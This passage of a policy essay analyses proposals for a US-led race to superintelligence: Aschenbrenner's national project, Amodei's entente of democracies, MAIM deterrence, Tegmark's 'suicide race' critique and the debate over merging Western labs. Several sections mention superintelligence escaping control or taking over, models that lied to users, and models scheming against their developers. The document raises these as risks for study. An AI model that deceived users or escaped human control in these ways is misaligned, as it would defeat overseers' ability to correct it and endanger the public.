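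His alternative is to get ahead first and negotiate afterwards. The United States would pool its efforts with Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies, much as Churchill and Roosevelt did for nuclear weapons in the secret Quebec Agreement. The allies would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. The allies would make China an offer once it was clear that the United States would win, with a guarantee that nobody would interfere in China's affairs.

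In Hobbes's terms this is close to sovereignty by acquisition, and China would have reason to worry that nobody would be strong enough to hold the United States to its guarantee. China might also attack before it lost for good. Aschenbrenner says the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous", but he hopes the offer will make a last-ditch attack unnecessary.

Nuclear history supports this plan less than he claims. He says the only path that has worked is trading peaceful nuclear technology for non-proliferation, backed by American military power. But the United States offered the Baruch Plan in 1946, while it had a nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow both promoted it. The treaty is better evidence that two rivals can restrain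 third parties together than that a winner can restrain its main rival.

Aschenbrenner could answer that the early nuclear monopoly was weak, because the United States had few bombs and a public tired of war, whereas superintelligence would give an overwhelming military advantage. In that case, the offer works only if his highest estimate of that advantage is right and the United States is willing to threaten to use it.

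### What Washington took from the essay

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essay as "an excellent and important read". In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data centre companies through long-term contracts, and the defence secretary to give their supplies top priority. Like Aschenbrenner, the commission called for a race to AGI, but its recommendation did not include his plan to use part of the lead for safety work or his offer to rivals.

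Nobody knows how much of this Aschenbrenner caused. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) mentions the recommendation and his manifesto together, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account is "performative" rather than descriptive, because presenting AI as a contest between nations makes that dangerous contest more likely. The Commission's wording is consistent with that concern. But someone who sincerely expects a race would not prevent it by keeping quiet, since officials could reach the same view on their own and would then have less time to prepare.

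President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the resemblance is weaker in its design. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and to use AI for research in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors. The mission aims to speed up science, not to build an AGI. It gives nobody a monopoly, and the frontier labs take part as competing private companies. An executive order also cannot appropriate money, whereas Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars.

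Officials used the comparison anyway. Gibbons recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, his department wrote on X that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win.

Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy. A nuclear weapon can kill millions within half an hour of a launch order. With AI, she expects the harm to come later, when malicious people use models that a company has already released, and nothing in nuclear history resembles the public release of a general-purpose tool that its users can improve. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, complains more broadly that people choose historical stories that end reassuringly. The Manhattan Project probably appeals to Americans partly because they remember it as a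 race they won. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude from the same history that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

Aschenbrenner partly answers Gibbons. He makes the comparison because of superintelligence's military value, and he expects private companies to develop its civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over. He also notes that his project would be far more private than any earlier programme for a weapon of mass destruction. But Gibbons is worried about the weaker models that companies already sell to everybody, and guarding the most powerful model from spies would do little about those.

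### Would rivals let it happen?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be decisive, but they argue that a rival government would try to sabotage the project if it feared permanent domination or an AI that nobody could control. The rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that a Manhattan Project for AI would be impossible to hide and would provoke this kind of sabotage.

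*Superintelligence Strategy* disputes the transition premise. Its objection matches Hobbes's argument about anticipation, in that rivals who fear being dominated would strike the would-be sovereign first. The paper proposes making the standoff stable instead. Governments could, for example, build data centres far from cities and make clear which AI projects they would treat as a bid for dominance. They would also keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

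MAIM has weaknesses of its own. A rival would have to judge when ordinary AI development had become a bid for superintelligence, without an event as obvious as a missile launch. Satellites that can spot a huge data centre cannot detect better algorithms, to which Aschenbrenner attributes about half of AI progress. A developer can also divide its work among several sites and keep copies of the weights, so an attack might delay it by only a few months. And bombing an American data centre could start a nuclear war, which China might fear more than falling behind.

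These points make sabotage less reliable, but the national project would still be dangerous if a rival merely thought sabotage might work, because even a failed attack could start a war. Aschenbrenner expects attempts to disable superintelligence clusters and wants the government to protect them. Building strong protection could temporarily increase the risk of attack, because a rival that saw the work underway would have a reason to strike before it was finished. An early offer to China would reduce the motive for sabotage more than a late one, but the United States would be giving away part of its lead before it knew that it had won.

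### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. If governments know that the first owner will have overwhelming military power, a government that is losing the race has a reason to go to war. If the technology is that powerful, losing control of it would be a disaster, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. They add that even a successful race would give a few people in the winning country enough power to undermine its democracy. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* makes the argument more briefly and compares the race to the nuclear arms race.

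Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Hammond's story of the x-ray glasses. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a country values restraint by both sides at 10, a race by both at 3, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Suppose also that it values racing alone at only 8, because it might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the country should hold back too when

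10*p* > 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 60%.

If racing alone is worth 12, the condition becomes 10*p* > 12*p* + 3(1 − *p*). No probability satisfies it, so the country should always race.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good winning would be. Someone who thinks the United States could control superintelligence and avoid a war should choose the higher number. Aschenbrenner seems to think the country could do both with a long enough lead, though he also writes that perhaps nobody is up to the task.

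Even with the lower number, a government should race if it thinks its rival is less than 60% likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore need a way, such as inspections, to make governments more confident that their rivals will hold back. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties is relevant because inspections are not much use if a cheat can gain a decisive advantage before anyone reacts. Inspections work better if building a superintelligence takes enormous data centres and at least a year or two.

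The trap also requires the rival to know that it is in a race. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped how important AGI was, which might have allowed the United States to get ahead quietly. But China would almost certainly notice a project that cost trillions of dollars and moved hundreds of leading researchers to a secure site, so the effort to build a long lead would give China a reason to start catching up.

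### His forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. He expected models to outdo people with doctorates in raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimisation. His prediction that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 looks nearly right, though it may be slightly early. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the company was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

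Spending has grown faster than he expected. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it related to AI. The entire Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers. Companies have raised these sums without a national project, so the government's ability to pay is no longer much of a reason to have one.

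His forecast for the largest single computer may be too high. He expected a training cluster around 2030 to cost at least $1 trillion and use 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects $200 billion and 9 gigawatts for that year, roughly the size he expected in 2028. Part of the difference probably comes from his rough assumption that chips would barely become more energy-efficient.

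The prediction about leaks to China is hard to judge because successful spying often goes undetected. In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Stolen secrets might explain such a small gap, but so might Chinese researchers' own discoveries or training on the outputs of American models. American labs also had stronger unreleased models. Still, if the true lead is anywhere near three months, the United States lacks the two-year lead his safety plan depends on.

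Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done much worse so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard that runs to 21 May 2026, found no merger of the labs, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. It also found that export controls had loosened. The government intervened in frontier AI in 2026, including through an export-control order, but the companies kept building the models. In December, Congress was considering bills to create a regulator, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Aschenbrenner had thought regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. He expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028, so he may still be right.

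In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The agreement doesn't limit what either country can build, so it is only slight evidence against his view that a safety treaty is fanciful.

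## 2024 to 2025: A coalition of democracies with a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner wanted allied countries to join a project that the US government would run. In October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay series, Dario Amodei proposed a looser arrangement in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models. He suggested that a coalition of democracies get ahead of everyone else in powerful AI and use its lead to offer terms to the rest of the world. He called this the "entente strategy", after the title of a then-forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation.

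Most of the essay is about the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases. The coalition comes up in a section on peace and government. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy. Autocrats depend on propaganda and surveillance, and AI will probably make both much more effective.

### The stick and the carrot

The coalition would first secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. This would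 isolate the worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a superior opponent. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and says it would be very hard to achieve.

He also hopes that democracies will get uncensored AI to people living under dictatorships. He imagines each of them carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. This makes the offer much less attractive to the governments that most need persuading. If China's leaders accepted, they would concede the military competition to a bloc that hoped its technology would help remove them. Aschenbrenner's version of the bargain at least included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

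Amodei described a narrower offer in a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of *ChinaTalk*. Chinese users could rent an American model for work on cancer drugs or energy, while the company running it blocked requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. An autocrat could accept that more easily. But the coalition could cut off the service at any time, and faster economic growth would help China pay for its armed forces even if nobody there asked the model about weapons.

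### The export-control essay

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%. Some people concluded that American limits on chip exports had failed, but Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) argues that they had not. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost more or less in line with that trend. Companies spend such savings on training smarter models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips.

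He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar". He did not expect the balance to last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and had a large industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such models. Since AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

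Amodei called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the relevant generation, worth around $1 billion. He thought smugglers could hide that much but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. He said the goal of the controls was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should get AI's benefits in science and medicine.

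A journalist at 404 Media replied that he would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if he had to, but that those were not the only choices. Amodei had left out a third possibility, in which neither country builds such a system, because he thought nobody could enforce it.

### Anarchy abroad and law at home

Schneider asked Amodei how someone who had warned about races could now want to win one. Amodei answered that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. He saw no equivalent arrangement between the United States and China, and said "We're kind of in a Hobbesian international anarchy."

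He therefore thought that a country that slowed down alone would lose its place. Opponents of AI regulation often said that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called this argument "absolutely correct". If the two countries were level, each would have to worry both that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would dominate it. Like Aschenbrenner, he wanted a lead of about two years so that the United States could spend six months of it on safety. He liked export controls because they lengthen the lead by slowing the rival, which leaves more time for care than speeding up the United States does.

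This argument shares Hobbes's diagnosis but not quite his solution, because Amodei did not think the coalition could rule for ever. He said that a plan to "crush our adversaries" would not even work. He expected the world to need some kind of international governance in the long run and wanted the United States to negotiate it from a position of strength.

### How a bloc differs from a sovereign

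Unlike the subjects of a Hobbesian sovereign, members of Amodei's coalition would keep their own governments and armies, with no authority above them to settle disputes. *Machines of Loving Grace* does not propose a treaty or voting rule. Several governments could object if one of them abused its power, which is an advantage over a single world authority. But the allies might also quarrel after a victory, as Hobbes warned. Most of the leading labs are American, so the other members would have to trust Washington to keep sharing. They would have some leverage, because Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

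Outsiders would be in a worse position because they would face a military power they had never accepted and could join only on its terms, which again resembles sovereignty by acquisition. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or the country would stop being a great power. It adds that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not produce this result, which depends on the gap in capabilities. China would therefore have little reason to accept the entente's terms if the lead were small, and a strong reason to prevent any lead large enough to make those terms persuasive.

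### Holding the lead and using it well

Amodei told Schneider that a gap of more than two years was not feasible, and that even keeping spies from stealing the best models for two years would be "quite challenging". He hoped that American counterintelligence would help, and that the models would too as they got better at computer security.

Other writers doubt that the lead can last. The Lowy Institute quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare in 2026 that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that others rapidly copy what the leader learns. The record so far favours these writers. Amodei's own estimate of DeepSeek's lag and Raschka's later figure of three months are both well below two years.

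Defenders of export controls can reply that the lead depends on how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as on the quality of its best model. A country with a tenth as many chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of an equally good model, so it would have far fewer of them doing AI research or controlling drones. That could give the country with more chips a large military advantage. It would not give that country the six months for safety, which depend on how soon its rival can build a dangerous system at all.

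The strategy also depends on governments wanting to restrict chip exports. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

The premise about good use assumes that autocracies would use a lead badly and that democracies would not. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes the first assumption. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether the state is aggressive. Amodei had said that China's government behaves aggressively abroad, but an elected government can do that too. In a 2026 restatement of the case for democratic leadership, Anthropic shares Buterin's worry that AI would free autocrats from needing human enforcers, but AI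 would also free elected governments from that need. Voters could still remove those governments, as long as elections survived, but people outside the coalition would have no vote. The Decoder reported that Amodei, in his first essay of 2026, asks democracies not to use AI in ways that make them more like their adversaries.

### Tegmark: nobody wins a suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety group at MIT, attacked a different premise in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), published in the same month as Amodei's first essay. He argues that the case for the entente depends on its members controlling what they build. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose if either one finishes.

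Tegmark's reason is that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks most alignment work trains models not to say harmful things, which does not show what their goals are, and compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Research on controlling the systems he expected to come first, language models combined with memory and other software tools, was even more primitive. He also points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could take over, though unlike him they expect not to lose control. He argues that if the West scales quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners.

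*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues in terms close to Hobbes's. A state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, but if the superintelligence escapes control, it may itself become the "hierarch". The coalition would then have created a sovereign that no one had chosen. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish country.

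Tegmark's alternative to the entente is "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Regulators expect a jet engine's chance of failure to be below 0.0001% per hour, and he wants AGI developers to give a similar figure before they may build or release a system. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for an AGI, so in practice the standard would ban AGI until somebody worked out how.

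Tegmark's proposal is also partly Hobbesian. He expects that once the United States and China have separately adopted standards, they will join in "strong-arming" the rest of the world into doing the same. Smaller countries would then face two overwhelming powers instead of one coalition, though those powers would be enforcing a limit on AI rather than their own lead in it.

A commenter on the essay thought the disagreement was about which danger is greater, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei considered the second much more likely. Tegmark replied that building AGI would still be crazy without a convincing plan for controlling it. He is right if the chance of losing control is high, but a person who thinks authoritarian rule is the likely alternative could reasonably accept a 5% risk of losing control.

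### Ó hÉigeartaigh: is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, warned with Cave in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could encourage corner-cutting and conflict. His 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost only Westerners promote the stronger versions of the story. Many of them stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies, a point he repeats in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

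Some of the best evidence about China's aims is in the Transformer article, which draws on a later paper he co-wrote:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population.
- The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI.
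- The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need.
- Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The article also gives an example of the race story being used as a sales technique. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars, on the grounds that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

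This is good evidence against a Chinese crash programme, but weaker evidence about what China's leaders want in the long run. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and their companies may spend less because export controls limit the chips they can buy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), though he also warned of "unprecedented risks". A state racing in secret would not announce it in an industrial plan, although it would have trouble hiding the data centres. Later work mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the two countries are in such a race, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear intent on one.

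### If only one side holds back

Amodei mainly answers such critics by arguing that restraint by one side leaves the other ahead. Tegmark's definition partly supports Amodei, because if both sides lose when either finishes the race, a country that drops out is safe only if its rival does too.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two criticisms fit together. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of losing control of AI, and the coalition wins 80% of the time if humans keep control. Racing then ends well with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Suppose also that holding back ends well if China holds back too, but is as bad as losing control if China continues alone. The coalition should then hold back only if it thinks China is more than 64% likely to do so. If the risk of losing control is 90%, racing ends well only 8% of the time, and a 10% chance that China holds back is enough to justify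 holding back. Tegmark's argument supports a higher estimate of the risk of losing control, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence supports a higher estimate of the chance that China holds back.

Amodei said the arguments that AI endangers civilisation worried him but were nowhere near strong enough to persuade two superpowers to stop. He told people who wanted a pause that they first had to produce compelling evidence. As he understood it, China had shown little interest when American officials tried to discuss AI safety. He still thought governments should pursue treaties, which he said might make things 10% safer.

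He could add that his case for export controls does not depend on China racing now. A government that treats AI as ordinary industrial technology in 2025 could change its mind in 2027, and its supply of chips would then matter. This is a good reason to withhold chips but a poor reason to scale quickly, because if China is not trying to build superintelligence, the coalition has less need to hurry, and hurrying may persuade China to start. Transformer reports that after the Trump administration published an AI plan whose first line declared a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan had made the work of safety advocates in China very hard.

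The argument about one-sided restraint is also weaker for American companies competing with one another because, as Amodei says, one law can bind all of them. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that these companies are the ones racing, the US government is already the common power that Hobbes thought necessary to restrain rivals, and it could slow all the companies down by about as much as the country's lead over China allows.

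## 2024 to 2025: Merging Western laboratories into one project

A law that slowed every American lab equally would still leave several companies building frontier models, and some writers wanted only one. Aschenbrenner had suggested in *Situational Awareness* that the labs might merge into a joint venture with the government. Earlier, in 2023, Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety to get the leading labs working together with the state. A merger like this is less ambitious than MAGIC's worldwide monopoly. It needs no treaty, because one government already has legal authority over nearly all the companies involved.

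The argument for merging is mostly about security. American labs would stop racing each other, so they would have less reason to skimp on safety tests. They could pool their computing chips, get further ahead of China and use the extra time to check their work. Spies would also have fewer places to steal model weights from.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note published by Forethought. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They use "Western" to mean mostly American. They expect AGI too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it first, and they treat Google DeepMind as effectively American because most of its data centres are in the United States.

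### Would one project race less?

A merger would by definition end competition between Western labs, but Davidson and Hadshar think it might reduce racing less than expected. Teams inside a single project can still compete. A regulator could also set rules for several companies so that none gains by cutting corners. Competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can identify them.

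That last condition is hard to meet. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one company's AI was aligned and another's was not. Davidson replied that customers could rely on experts or a regulator, as they often do. In 2025 the commenter pointed out that several companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and that many people, including him, had switched to those models because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against his view, but only slightly, because he did not expect a typical government project to do much better.

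The effect of a merger on racing with China depends on the size of the American lead. As Aschenbrenner and Amodei also argued, a long enough lead leaves time to pause for safety work. Speeding up American AI now might therefore reduce racing later, if the United States uses the time it gains for safety work. Davidson and Hadshar note that this is more likely if the winner of the race takes nearly everything, if governments act rationally and if they know how large the lead is.

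Several things could cancel the gain. China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps faster and more efficiently, or by trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A president who merges the labs to beat China may also find it politically very hard to announce a pause a year later, even with a comfortable lead.

Pooling the chips might not speed up research. In the LessWrong discussion, John Wentworth argued that a merger would slow progress a great deal. The Manhattan Project, which someone raised as a counterexample, did not replace a set of competing projects, because almost nobody in the West was working on an atomic bomb before it began. Nuclear fusion is a closer comparison. In the 1960s, many groups were trying different reactor designs. Then supporters of one design, the tokamak, showed how its performance should improve with size and won most of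 the government money for building bigger reactors, and progress became very slow. Another commenter replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, and that its difficulty probably caused the concentration of funding rather than the reverse.

The fusion case isn't conclusive, but AI has a similar weakness. Researchers know that bigger training runs produce better models, which gives the head of a merged project a good excuse to devote all its resources to scale and drop the alternatives. Another commenter argued that labs differ in how they hire, set priorities and fix failed training runs, and that a single project would probably be worse run than the best of several competing ones.

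Slower progress would please people who fear AI itself, and some commenters saw it as a reason to merge. A single project would also be easier to stop if its researchers found signs that a model was scheming against them. One of the two authors called this a reasonable position but disliked relying on bureaucracy, because it would also slow safety work. If the merger slows American research, it will probably not produce a larger lead over China, so supporters of merging have to choose between these benefits.

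### One larger target

A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and close access to the government's experts. Davidson and Hadshar answer that the government could protect several companies, or set strict standards and let the companies pay for the security themselves. In the discussion, one of them estimated that the government could give two to five projects the security needed to resist attacks by capable states.

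Commenters were sceptical because several labs are only as secure as the weakest one. One commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a merged project. With three separate labs, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance at each falls to 33%, but the chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 70% (1 − 0.67³). For three labs to be as safe as one, the chance at each would have to be below about 21%.

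This calculation makes some assumptions that favour merging. It assumes that the three labs are equally advanced, so that a theft from any of them is equally bad, and that the theft attempts are independent. It also assumes that a merger wouldn't make the thief try harder, but Davidson and Hadshar think it would. If China responded to the merger with a bigger operation that raised its chance of success from 50% to 70%, merging would no longer have an advantage.

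One commenter questioned why a merger would make China try harder to steal a model. The commenter argued that a model of a given ability is equally useful to a thief whoever owns it, so a merger that improves security should make theft less likely. The authors replied that a government taking over a whole industry to build AGI as fast as possible would signal to its rivals that it intends to dominate and that it considers AGI more important than almost anything else. The commenter thought this plausible but said that "incentive" was the wrong word, and the authors changed it to "motivation". They accepted that a merger for safety would send a different signal, but thought a merger to beat China much more likely.

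The attacks might also come earlier, before the project had finished its defences. The project's size is another problem. In an example from the discussion, three labs employ 100 people each, but heavy government spending expands the merged project to 1,000 people, giving a spy more than three times as many to recruit or deceive.

A merger would also leave some weaknesses in place, because a single project would buy from the same suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, and that an adversary could use many of these components for surveillance.

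Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to overcome better defences and would have more reason to try. Merging would therefore do more to address the spread of dangerous AI than the race between the United States and China, although supporters usually emphasise the race.

### Promised checks and real competitors

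In their analysis, the strongest effect of a merger is on power. A single project would hold more resources than any one of several competitors, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to notice its misconduct and a reason to expose it. It would have less need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can give one project far more attention than each of six. That closeness would give the project the state's resources and deprive the state of an independent source of expertise.

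The designers of a merged project could try to limit these effects by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publishing its risk assessments, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar consider such rules weaker than competition because the rules are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". If one of five companies keeps its best model to itself, its customers can go to the other four without anyone having to enforce a rule. But someone would have to enforce a rule that a monopoly must sell its best model, and by the time the monopoly breaks it, it may be the most powerful organisation in the country.

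Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had that much power. Hobbes had a similar doubt about conditions on a sovereign and so argued for unconditional rule, whereas Davidson and Hadshar argue against creating the sovereign.

Competition isn't a perfect check either. One commenter imagined a market in which it costs $10 million to start selling a model, a single seller earns $100 million, and several sellers drive the price down until nobody earns anything. Each company might then keep its best model for its own use. The reply was that this probably wouldn't last, since any of the companies could start selling its best model at any time, and the commenter came to agree that it was unlikely. A more serious problem arises if one lab's AI starts to improve itself and gets so far ahead that the other labs can no longer restrain it.

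### The verdict, and what would reverse it

Davidson and Hadshar mainly conclude that it is very unclear whether merging the labs would be good or bad, and that no one should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad, because it would concentrate power. They think a merger would do little to reduce the risk of AI taking over, because it would probably intensify the race with China and because regulation could deal with much of the racing at home.

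They list several ways they could be wrong:

- The government might be able to secure one project but not several.
- Regulation might fail to slow the companies down. The authors admit that good regulation is hard to write for risks that people are only starting to understand.
- China might lack the chips to respond, so that a merger really did lengthen the American lead.
- Somebody might design a project that reliably shares its technology and cannot seize power. They had seen nothing very convincing.
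- The danger from AI itself might be so large that it outweighs the danger from the people who control it.

Several readers thought the last possibility was crucial. The authors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate, and they had not modelled how it trades off against the risk of dictatorship. One commenter argued that the concentration of human power only matters if humans stay in control, so a reader who expects AI to take over should mostly care about how careful the leading project is. The authors replied that a higher estimate would not make merging clearly good, because a merger that intensified the race with China could itself make a takeover more likely. That reply is fair, but it depends on their guess about how China would respond, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence suggests that the Chinese government had not been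 trying very hard to build AGI. A merger might persuade it to try harder, or it might carry on as before.

Another commenter thought debating whether to merge was less useful than planning for a merger, because a president would probably make the decision with a few advisers and leave the details to officials, who are easier to influence. The authors also prefer work that would help whether or not the laboratories merge, such as better security and ways to detect hidden loyalties in AI systems. They expect the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects.

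### Is a merger coming anyway?

People who want to plan a merger often argue that it is inevitable. Davidson and Hadshar reject three reasons for believing this, though they agree that if a merger were inevitable, it would be better to start designing a good one early.

Rising training costs should reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. If AGI would earn more than twice what it costs to train, two companies could split the revenue and both make money. Competition law also discourages monopoly.

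A lab whose AI speeds up its own research might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Davidson tends to define as control of more than 99% of economic output and the ability to keep it indefinitely. That would centralise everything, whether or not anyone had planned it. The authors are very worried about this but think governments could prevent it. They suggest, among other things, making the leading lab sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated it had been doing, that rule would keep competitors about a year behind. During an intelligence explosion, though, a tenfold gain might take weeks, and nobody knows whether a lab in that position would obey the rule.

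The government will almost certainly want to be involved for national security reasons, but it could do this through contracts and partnerships, without a single project.

### One bad apple or one good one

The most important objection on LessWrong applied Bostrom's urn to AI projects. Each AGI is a ball drawn from the urn, and some balls are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. The commenter believed that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one doesn't help much. On this view, the world should have as few projects as possible, inspect each new system carefully, and use the aligned ones to improve the odds before building another.

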